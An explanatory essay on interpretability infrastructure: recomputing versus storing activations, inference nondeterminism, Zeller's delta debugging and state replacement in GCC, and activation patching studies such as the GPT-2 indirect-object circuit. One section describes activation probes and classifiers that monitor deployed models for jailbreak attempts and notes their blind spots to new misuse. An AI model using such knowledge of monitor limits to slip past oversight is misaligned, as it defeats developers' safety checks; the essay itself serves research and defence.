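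Researchers can recompute attention weights from the residual stream instead of storing them. A layer's attention weights depend only on the layer's parameters and the residual stream entering it, so researchers don't need to run the earlier layers again. Computation can restart from a saved residual stream vector, as it can from a checkpoint in rr.

Whether to save activations depends on how often a researcher will use them. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running a million tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second finishes in about 80 seconds. Reading the 262 GB of saved vectors at 1 GB per second takes more than four minutes. For a single experiment, recomputing may therefore be faster, although it occupies an expensive GPU, while an idle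 disk costs little.

Google DeepMind faced this choice on a large scale when it trained the sparse autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these directions will be easier to interpret than individual neurons. Training one autoencoder takes billions of activation vectors.

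The Gemma Scope team saved activations as 32-bit numbers. The activations for eight billion tokens took up about 100 TiB for one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 17 PiB for all the chosen places in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. The team stored them because they wanted to retrain their autoencoders with different settings, and they estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. If they had known the settings in advance, they could have trained the autoencoders together as the model ran, without storing the activations.

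Disk speed was also a problem. Training a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second, and many training jobs needed the same data. The team set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to several jobs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models, reports storing about 110 petabytes of data but does not specify how much of this was activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe autoencoders for every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters in the accompanying technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*. They also trained some autoencoders that combine several layers, which take more input data as the number of layers grows.

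### Repeating a forward pass exactly

Researchers who recompute activations instead of storing them assume that the second forward pass will match the first. Two runs can differ for several reasons, although in principle the tokens and parameters determine every activation.

Sampling is the most familiar source of variation between runs. A language model usually chooses each new token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can lead to different text. Sampling happens after the forward pass and does not affect that pass's activations. A researcher who saves the generated tokens can feed them back into the model in order, much as rr supplies the recorded result of a system call. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token.

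Even at temperature zero, a model's outputs often differ between runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and others asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

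The differences begin with rounding, which depends on the order of additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the larger number, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The usual kernels in a forward pass avoid operations whose order depends on which GPU thread finishes first, although many people assumed that parallel threads add numbers in an unpredictable order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

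The order of additions can instead depend on the number of prompts in a batch. A server processes requests from many users together, and the kernels divide the work differently for large and small batches to keep the GPU busy. Users cannot know how busy the server will be, so the resulting differences in rounding look random to them. These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal logits, they can change which one the model chooses, and all later text depends on that choice.

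Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. rr also gives up some speed to make runs repeatable, because it does less work in parallel.

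*LLM-42* (2026) also found that a single request needing a deterministic answer forced the whole batch to use slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56 per cent. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and controls the shapes of the batches they receive, partly by adding padding. Its throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than the earlier method's. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that the type and number of GPUs can also change a model's output.

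Mixture-of-experts models can magnify a rounding difference. In these models, a router scores several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which produces very different activations.

This causes problems in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains the model on it, often with slightly different arithmetic. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduces a partial form of record and replay. The first program saves which experts it used for each token, and the second uses the same ones but recalculates how much weight each expert gets. In tests for *Relax* (2026), this method reduced the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities by about 38 per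 cent. It made each training step 32 per cent slower in one system and 1.9 per cent slower in another. Most of the difference remained because the programs still rounded differently.

A researcher who uses the same software, hardware and batch for both runs can generally expect identical activations. Rounding can differ if, for example, the researcher caches activations from batches of 64 prompts and compares them with activations from a prompt run alone. Running one unaltered prompt both ways shows how much of the difference in activations comes from rounding.

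### Reading activations in deployed models

Deployed models can also have hooks that run all the time. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, such as how likely a conversation is to be about making a weapon. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. With the dimensions used above, a linear probe that reads every layer performs 131,072 multiplications per token, while the model itself uses about 8 billion parameters.

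Anthropic's earlier safeguards used the text of a conversation rather than the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that read this text and block attempts to get around Claude's restrictions. These classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

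For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe resisted attacks nearly as well as separate classifiers did. The researchers then combined it with a small classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. On exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination was more robust than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth as much compute.

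The linear probe and the small classifier work well together partly because they make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one was more likely to catch an attack that the other missed. Performance depended heavily on smoothing the scores across tokens and giving some tokens more weight than others during training.

A Google team has also added linear probes or similar classifiers to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

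These systems limit storage and computation somewhat as DTrace does. The linear probe reduces a large vector to one score, after which the server can discard the vector. In a two-stage system, that score can act as a predicate, so that the classifier that needs more compute runs only on suspicious conversations. But someone must choose the property and train the linear probe before deployment. If a new kind of misuse appears, the saved scores may not help, and investigators would have to run the conversations through the model again.

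### Who can attach to a model

Anyone with a copy of Photoshop can run it under a debugger without Adobe's help. Researchers can likewise inspect a running model if its developer has published its parameters. For example, they can download Gemma 3, attach hooks to any layer and use the autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2, if their hardware is powerful enough.

NDIF, the shared service for NNsight experiments, runs models for users so they don't need the hardware themselves. As with DTrace, several people can observe the same system at once and record different things. However, users can only study models that the service hosts, and it can only host models whose parameters it has.

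Closed models such as Claude and Gemini run only on computers that their developers control or approve. Like users of a web service, their users can see responses but cannot attach a debugger to the server. As of late 2026, the ordinary commercial interfaces to these models return text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not activations. That is why the work on linear probes for Claude and Gemini came from Anthropic and Google.

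Outside evaluators of closed models can examine activations only if the developer agrees. The developer could send them saved activations, but the evaluators would have to trust that the files came from the right model and prompt. Checking this would require another forward pass on the same model, and small differences in rounding could make a genuine record fail an exact comparison. *IsoMoE* lists auditing among the activities that such differences hinder.

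Alternatively, a developer could run an evaluator's experiment on its own computers and return only the results, as NDIF does for open models. The developer would still have a reason to limit what it returned, because an evaluator with enough pairs of activations from before and after a matrix multiplication could solve for the matrix and recover part of the model.

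## How debuggers overwrite program state to find causes

A recording of a run contains the values a program computed, but it does not show which of them caused the result. A programmer who suspects a variable can change its value in a debugger. If the program then no longer crashes, the old value was a cause, in the sense that the crash would not have happened without it. Doing this by hand is impractical in a large program, which may hold tens of thousands of values, most with no obvious alternative.

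In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) automated the experiment of overwriting program state to find causes. His tool, HOWCOME, takes two runs that end differently, copies part of one run's state into the other, and resumes execution. This state replacement is the closest software precedent for activation patching.

### A crash in the GCC compiler

Zeller's main test case was a bug in GCC 2.95.2, a widely used C compiler. With optimisation on, GCC crashed on a short program, fail.c, which contains the expression z[0] + 1.0, but compiled it normally without the characters "+1.0". Zeller found these characters with an automatic search that removed parts of the file and took 21 tests, or about two seconds.

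He could not tell from the characters how to repair GCC, because the code that handles arithmetic is scattered throughout the compiler. He therefore ran GCC on fail.c and on pass.c, a copy without "+1.0", and used the GDB debugger to stop both runs at the same place. HOWCOME then listed the variables whose values differed. Copying all these values from the failing run into the passing run should make the passing run crash too, but most of the differences probably have nothing to do with the crash.

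To test a smaller selection, HOWCOME starts GCC on pass.c again, stops it at the same place, copies in the selected values and lets it continue. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Fail:** GCC crashes at the same instruction as in the original failure, with the same functions on the call stack.
- **Pass:** GCC finishes normally.
- **Unresolved:** anything else happens, such as a different crash or an unfamiliar error message.

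### Delta debugging

Testing every possible selection would take far too long, since 871 differences have 2⁸⁷¹ combinations. HOWCOME uses a search method called delta debugging, which keeps track of two sets of differences. Copying the "passing set" into the run on pass.c still lets GCC finish, while copying the "failing set" makes it crash. At the start, the passing set is empty and the failing set contains every difference. In slightly simplified form, the search then works as follows:

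1. Take the differences that are in the failing set but not in the passing set, and divide them into two parts.
2. For each part, test the passing set with that part added, and the failing set with that part removed.
3. If a test fails, the differences used in it become the new failing set. If it passes, they become the new passing set. In both cases, return to step 1.
4. If every test is unresolved, divide the differences into twice as many parts and return to step 2. Each test is then closer to one of the original runs, so it is less likely to be unresolved.
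5. Stop when each part is a single difference and no test brings the two sets closer together.

If no test is unresolved, the search is a binary search and takes at most log₂ *n* tests for *n* differences. If nearly all tests are unresolved, it can take *n*² + 3*n* tests. For 871 differences, the best case is about 10 tests and the worst case is 761,254.

Zeller's tool examined GCC at three places, with these results:

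| Place in the run | Differences | Tests | Difference that caused the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 1 | 0 | Name of the input file |
| Start of an optimisation step | 871 | 44 | An extra "PLUS" node |
| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that creates a loop |

At the second place, GCC had translated the input into a tree of operations and was about to optimise it. HOWCOME began by copying 436 values from the failing run, which Zeller calls a "rather insane thing to do", and GCC stopped with an error about inconsistent state. Copying the other half did not work either. The tool then tried smaller groups until some tests passed, and isolated one node of the tree, which represents the addition in "+1.0".

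At the third place, about half the tests reproduced the crash, so the search went faster. It isolated a single pointer that made a node of the tree its own grandchild. A function that calls itself on each node's children therefore never reached the end of the tree, and GCC crashed. HOWCOME reported the whole sequence, from the file name to the extra node, the loop and the crash, without help from a programmer.

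HOWCOME spent most of its time reading program state. Each of the six extractions took 15 to 20 minutes because HOWCOME had to pass tens of thousands of values through GDB's command line. At the second place, a test took 20 to 27 seconds, of which GCC itself used only one. Zeller estimated that bypassing the command line would make access to the state 10 to 1,000 times faster.

### Pointers and memory graphs

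Pointers are harder to copy between runs than numbers such as line counts. In one of Zeller's examples, a pointer called first\_loop\_store\_insn contains the address 0x81fc4e4 in the failing run and 0x81fc4a0 in the passing run. The two runs have arranged their memory differently, so the failing run's address probably has little meaning in the passing run. If HOWCOME copies it, GCC tries to use whatever is at that address and crashes immediately. This crash is unrelated to the original bug, so the test is unresolved.

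HOWCOME deals with this by representing each program's state as a memory graph. Each vertex is a value, and each edge is a way to get from one value to another, such as following a pointer or selecting an array element. To build the graph, the tool starts from the program's named variables and follows all the pointers it finds. Routes that lead to the same address and type end at the same vertex. The tool identifies each value by how the program reaches it, so addresses no longer matter in the comparison.

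The tool then looks for the largest part the two graphs share. On big graphs this search is too slow, so HOWCOME walks through both graphs from the top and keeps whatever matches. Each remaining vertex exists in only one run and becomes a difference to test. Suppose a list contains 14, 18, 20 and 22 in the passing run and 14, 15, 18 and 22 in the failing run. A comparison by position would find that the second and third elements have changed. With memory graphs, HOWCOME finds two separate differences, an inserted 15 and a deleted 20, and can apply either without the other.

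To copy the extra PLUS node, HOWCOME made the passing run allocate 12 bytes of new memory, filled in the node's fields and attached it at the corresponding place in the tree. Activations such as residual stream vectors contain no memory addresses, so a researcher can copy them from one forward pass of a model to another without these steps.

### Why state replacement works and what it misses

Zeller was surprised that he could give variables "more or less meaningless values and get away with it". He offers several explanations. The values all come from a real, consistent state, and a mixture of two such states is often consistent too. In a well-organised program, only a few variables should control any given behaviour. If a mixture does something that neither original run did, the test is usually unresolved, so delta debugging discards the result and tries another selection of variables.

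The last explanation assumes that invalid mixtures can be detected, which Sumner and Zhang later disputed. Zeller's test counts a crash only if it happens at the original instruction with the original call stack. Activation patching has no natural counterpart to an unresolved test, because a forward pass produces logits however strange the mixture of activations.

State replacement also needs a second run that is similar to the first but has a different outcome. The choice of this run determines which causes the tool can find, because a variable with the same value in both runs never appears in the results, even if that value is wrong. Delta debugging returns only one cause when there may be several. Many changes to fail.c besides removing "+1.0" would prevent the GCC crash, and each would lead to a different explanation.

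A cause is also not always a mistake. The PLUS node causes the crash, but GCC created it correctly, because the input contains an addition. Zeller had to decide that the PLUS node was correct and the loop was not. Narrowing the interval between them led him to seven lines of code that rewrite (*a* + *b*) × *c* as *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*. GCC used the same node for both copies of *c*, which created the loop, and the developers fixed the bug by making a separate copy of the node.

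Zeller also applied HOWCOME to four other programs, including the GDB debugger. Each search ended with a single difference after at most 42 tests, but he expected the method to do worse on numerical and cryptographic programs, where a large part of the state may determine the outcome. Delta debugging could then run many tests without reducing the difference much. A neural network is a numerical program, so researchers have less reason to expect a behaviour to depend on one value.

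### Finding when the cause changes

HOWCOME can isolate a cause at any moment when the two runs are comparable, but a long run has millions of moments. Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, looked for the moments when the cause of a failure shifts from one variable to another, which they called cause transitions.

Their example is a small program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints "7 8 9", but given 11 and 14, it prints "0 11". The program passes its sorting function a length that is one too large, so the function also sorts whatever comes next in memory. In the failing run, this extra number is 0, which moves to the front of the list. In the passing run, it is 1961, which stays at the end, where the program does not print it.

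When the sorting function starts, 12 variables differ between the runs. Delta debugging isolates a[2], the third element of the array. Changing it from 7 to 0 in the passing run makes the program print "0 8 9", and changing it from 0 to 7 in the failing run makes it print "7 11". Although a[2] affects the output in both runs, the real mistake is the size of the list, which comparing the runs cannot isolate because it is one too large in both.

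Cause transitions, the points where the cause of the failure moves from one variable to another, help locate the bug. Before the call to the sorting function, argc, the number of command-line arguments plus one, determines whether the program fails. After the call, a[2] does. The cause then moves to a temporary variable and finally to a[0], which the program prints. The transition from argc to a[2] leads to the line that calls the sorting function, where the programmer passed the wrong size.

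To find the transitions, Cleve and Zeller first isolate a cause near the beginning of the run and another near the end. If the two causes are different variables, they isolate the cause at a point in between, then repeat this for each interval in which the cause changes. Finding *m* transitions in a run of *n* steps requires about *m* log *n* complete delta debugging searches, each with many tests.

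On the GCC crash, this took about 12 hours and found nine transitions. The last was at a return statement, one step after the faulty code. The method could not identify the faulty code directly because only the failing run executes it, so the passing run has no state to compare. Even so, a programmer starting from the last transition would have had to examine very few of GCC's 338,000 lines.

Cleve and Zeller also tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs known as the Siemens suite. Most had one deliberately inserted mistake in a few hundred lines of code. They calculated how much of each program a programmer could ignore when searching outwards from the transitions. The programmer could ignore at least 90 per cent of the program in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier method that compares which code the two runs execute. The share of cases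 rose from 26 to 36 per cent if the programmer also skipped code that could not have affected the transitions.

Cleve and Zeller use this last figure to claim that cause transitions work twice as well as any earlier method. In calculating it, they assumed an ideal programmer who recognises every mistake on sight. They also chose, for each failing run, the passing run that produced the most transitions, although they report that the method still outperformed the earlier one when the passing run was chosen at random.

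### Reversing a single branch

In *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching* (2006), Zhang, Gupta and Gupta proposed altering a run by switching which way a conditional branch goes, since a branch has only two outcomes. They considered it difficult and slow to compare and change the memory of C programs, mainly because of pointers. Trying arbitrary new values was no better, because even one integer variable has an enormous number of possible values.

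Their tool reruns the failing program on the same input but forces one branch to go in the opposite direction. If the output becomes correct, the branch is a "critical predicate" and a likely clue to the mistake. The method requires knowing the correct output, but not having a passing run.

One of their examples is a bug in grep, a program that searches text. A search for the whole word "test" in the line "test1 test test2" found nothing, because grep matched the letters "test" in "test1", rejected them as not a whole word and stopped searching. The tool found two branches that, when reversed, made grep print the line. Both were close to the instruction that ended the search, and replacing this instruction with one that moves on to the next match fixed the bug.

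A program may execute the same branch thousands of times, and the tool reverses the branch in only one of these executions. It counts the executions with dynamic binary instrumentation, reverses the branch at the chosen one, and then removes its own code so that the program can finish undisturbed.

The order in which the tool tries the branches can greatly affect how many attempts it needs. For one bug in the program `make`, working backwards from the wrong output took 155,492 attempts. When Zhang and his colleagues started with the branches most closely connected to the output through the program's data and decisions, they needed only 102.

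With this ordering for all but one program, they found a critical predicate for 15 of 20 faults, of which 12 were real bugs that users or researchers had reported. Fourteen of these searches took less than 35 seconds each, and the other took about half an hour. In two of the five failures, the mistake was in a calculation, not in the choice of which code to run. The other three bugs were too complex to correct by reversing one branch. An unsuccessful search has to try every branch, which took up to six hours.

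Reversing a branch can create a situation that no real run would reach. If a loop should end when a counter equals 1,000, reversing that decision lets the counter pass 1,000, and the loop may never end. The tool stops such runs after a fixed limit. A change can also prevent a crash just by skipping the code that crashes, so the tool accepts a change only if the program reaches the original crash point and continues past it.

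### Trying values from other runs

*Fault localization using value replacement* (Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta, 2008) went back to changing values, but used only values that had occurred during the program's own tests. *Dynamic State Alteration Techniques for Automatically Locating Software Errors* (Jeffrey, 2009) describes the method in detail. The tool first runs all the tests and records every set of values that each statement uses. It then repeats each failing run many times, each time replacing the values at one statement with another recorded set and checking whether the final output becomes correct.

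A correct output does not prove that the statement is faulty, as one of Jeffrey's examples shows:

```
a = x + y          # should be x - y
if x < y:
    print(a)
else:
    print(a + 1)
```

If *x* and *y* are both 1, the program prints 3 instead of 1. Setting both to 0 in the faulty line corrects the output, but so does changing *a* from 2 to 0 in the last line. A second failing run, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, prints 1 instead of −1, and the tool can correct it at the faulty line or at "print(a)". Only changes at the faulty line can correct both runs. Value replacement therefore ranks statements by the number of failing runs in which a change can correct the output. This helps rule out statements that are unrelated to the mistake but where a change happens to compensate for it.

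Jeffrey tested value replacement on 129 faulty versions of the Siemens programs. It ranked a faulty statement first, without ties, in 39 cases. Tarantula, which only compares how often passing and failing runs execute each statement, did so in five. Value replacement uses Tarantula's scores to break ties, so the comparison measures what the altered runs add to those scores. Jeffrey also notes that Tarantula had done better than cause transitions in earlier work without changing a program's state, so altering a run does not by itself guarantee a better answer than counting which statements run.

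The search was slow, and one fault took more than 14 hours to find. In *Effective and Efficient Localization of Multiple Faults Using Value Replacement* (2009), Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta reduced this to 27 minutes by avoiding repeated work and running tests in parallel. The ranking also assumes that all the failing runs have the same cause. If a program has several mistakes, each may affect only some of the runs and receive a low rank, so they updated the rankings after a programmer fixed each mistake.

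The method did worst on a program that calculates statistics and prints decimal numbers. Jeffrey's tool accepts a change only if it makes the output exactly correct, and substituting a value from a different test rarely produces the right decimal. A language model's logits are also continuous numbers, so researchers who use activation patching generally measure how far the output moves towards the other run's output.

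## How activation patching overwrites one run with another

Activation patching does to a neural network roughly what Zeller's HOWCOME did to GCC. A researcher can repeat it across the network for two similar prompts with different answers to find which activations carry the difference between the prompts.

### The procedure and the score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". (Fred Zhang is not the Zhang who worked on predicate switching.) It takes three forward passes:

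1. Run the model on the clean prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and cache its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, about the Colosseum, and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with a hook that replaces one activation with its cached value from the clean run. All later layers compute from the new value.

The researcher runs the first two passes once and the third once for each activation they want to test. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, uses the same three passes and nearly the same prompts.

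A patch rarely changes the answer completely from "Rome" to "Paris", so researchers need a score for partial changes. A common one starts from the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch restored 60 per cent of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. A patch that pushes the model further towards "Rome" than the corrupted run scores below 0.

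Several activations can each score 1, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that a component is responsible for 60 per cent of the result. If the prompts differ in one token, replacing the residual stream at that token before the first layer always scores 1, because the model then has the same input as in the clean run. Replacing it at the last token after the last layer also scores 1, because the logits for the next token depend only on that vector. Scores from the layers in between are more informative, because they show at which layer the difference leaves the position of the changed token and at which layer it reaches the last position.

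The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode many things, including the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Setting an activation to zero, a form of ablation, removes all of these together. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. As with state replacement, the experiment cannot detect anything the two runs share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

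### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

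GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues label each by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

Patching the residual stream one layer and position at a time shows roughly where to look. Suppose the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so its answer is "John". In the early layers, patching in the clean vector at the changed name restores "Mary". In the late layers, patching there has little effect, but patching at the last word, "to", restores "Mary". The change happens around layers 7 and 8, so some component there must move information from the changed name to the last word.

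To find individual heads, Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction. They took activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, and copied them into the run on the original sentence. Patching a head that matters for the task should then reduce the logit difference.

An ordinary patch to one head also changes the input of every later head, so it can't show whether the patched head affects the output directly. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which measures the effect of a "sender" head on a chosen "receiver". They first cache the activations from both sentences. They then run the original sentence with the sender's output replaced by its output from the other sentence and every other head held at its original value, and save the receiver's resulting input. In a final run, they replace only the receiver's input with the saved one and let everything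 after it compute as usual.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to the indirect object, and Wang and colleagues called them name movers because they seem to copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed the vector for a name through each head's matrices and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 increased the logit difference. These "negative name movers" lower the logits of the names they attend to.

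Wang and colleagues then looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". These heads normally carry information from the second "John" to the last word, which makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

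That information could be the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching. They replaced the outputs of the four heads with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, the positions or both, and obtained these average logit differences:

| Repeated name in the other sentence | Same positions | Positions swapped |
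|---|---|---|
| The same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The original indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". Both kinds of information have an effect, but position has more. The six results are close to the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

where *p* is 1 if the positions are the same and −1 if they are swapped, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows of the table. A single patch on one pair of prompts would have shown that these heads matter, but not what they carry.

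Tracing back another step led to four earlier heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences where the names are in different positions reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the later four heads did. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these heads detect the repetition, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on its position.

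The full explanation contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. They also used the explanation to make a prediction: if the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the heads.

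*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3 per cent may be higher because they compared only the logits of the two names, so an answer could count as correct even if another word had a higher logit than either.

### Where the method came from

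Activation patching has several names because researchers developed it in different ways. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method from causal inference that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may have a direct effect on patients' health and an indirect effect through aspirin, if it causes headaches that lead them to take aspirin, which also affects their health.

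Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as a mediator, a component through which a change in the input affects the output. When they gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to about 13. They measured the indirect effect of one neuron by activation patching, which meant keeping the word "nurse" but setting the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they used the word "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

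Geiger and colleagues developed "interchange interventions" in 2020 and 2021, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers by first computing *x* + *y* and then adding *z*. In the algorithm, *x* + *y* is 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 9 for the inputs 4, 5 and 6. Replacing the first sum with the second in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly represent *x* + *y* from the network's second run into its first, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the algorithm was a set of logical rules. Researchers use a sweep to find where a difference is, but an interchange intervention also requires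 them to predict what each replacement should do.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced "causal tracing" to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran the same prompt twice, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" in the second run. They then restored one activation at a time in the noisy run to its value from the first. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual stream vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts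 about the subject.

Path patching came later the same year, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of the method of Vig and colleagues.

None of this work seems to derive from debugging. Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite neither Zeller nor any other work on finding faults in programs. Vig and colleagues credit causal inference, especially the work of Judea Pearl, and earlier research on interpretability, but not debugging. Activation patching and state replacement therefore seem to have been invented independently. Missing citations cannot rule out indirect influence, but a simpler explanation is that anyone who can repeat a computation exactly and change its intermediate values has an obvious way to test what causes the result.

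### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda call copying clean values into a corrupted run "denoising", and copying corrupted values into a clean run "noising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two experiments can give different results even when both are free of errors.

Suppose that a component C depends on two others, A and B, and that all three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it turns on only when A and B are both on. If it is an OR gate, either is enough. Patching A or B alone then has these results:

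| Type of gate | Denoising A or B | Noising A or B |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because the other is still off | Turns C off |
| OR | Turns C on | No effect, because the other is still on |

A researcher who used only denoising would miss A and B in the AND gate, while one who used only noising would miss them in the OR gate. Patching C works with either method. In real networks, a later head that depends on an earlier one can behave like part of an AND gate, and two heads that do the same job can behave like an OR gate.

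Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) identifies only the neuron. Restoring only the head's output has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer, because that output contains the results of everything before it.

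In denoising, a high score for a late-layer activation may only mean that the activation carries the necessary information. Earlier layers may already have done the computation of interest.

Delta debugging, as HOWCOME uses it, combines the two directions in one search.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on the corruption method. They compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, with replacing the key words with similar ones of the same token length, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

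For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible when Zhang and Nanda replaced words instead. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. This weakens the claim that a narrow range of layers retrieves facts, although Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak is an illusion. For some arithmetic problems in another model, replacing words gave the sharper result.

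Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that ordinary text does not. On clean sentences in the indirect-object task, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the name movers shifted their attention to "John". With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the four heads in layers 7 and 8. This recovered the whole logit difference in the sentences with replaced words (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it in the noisy ones (0.49).

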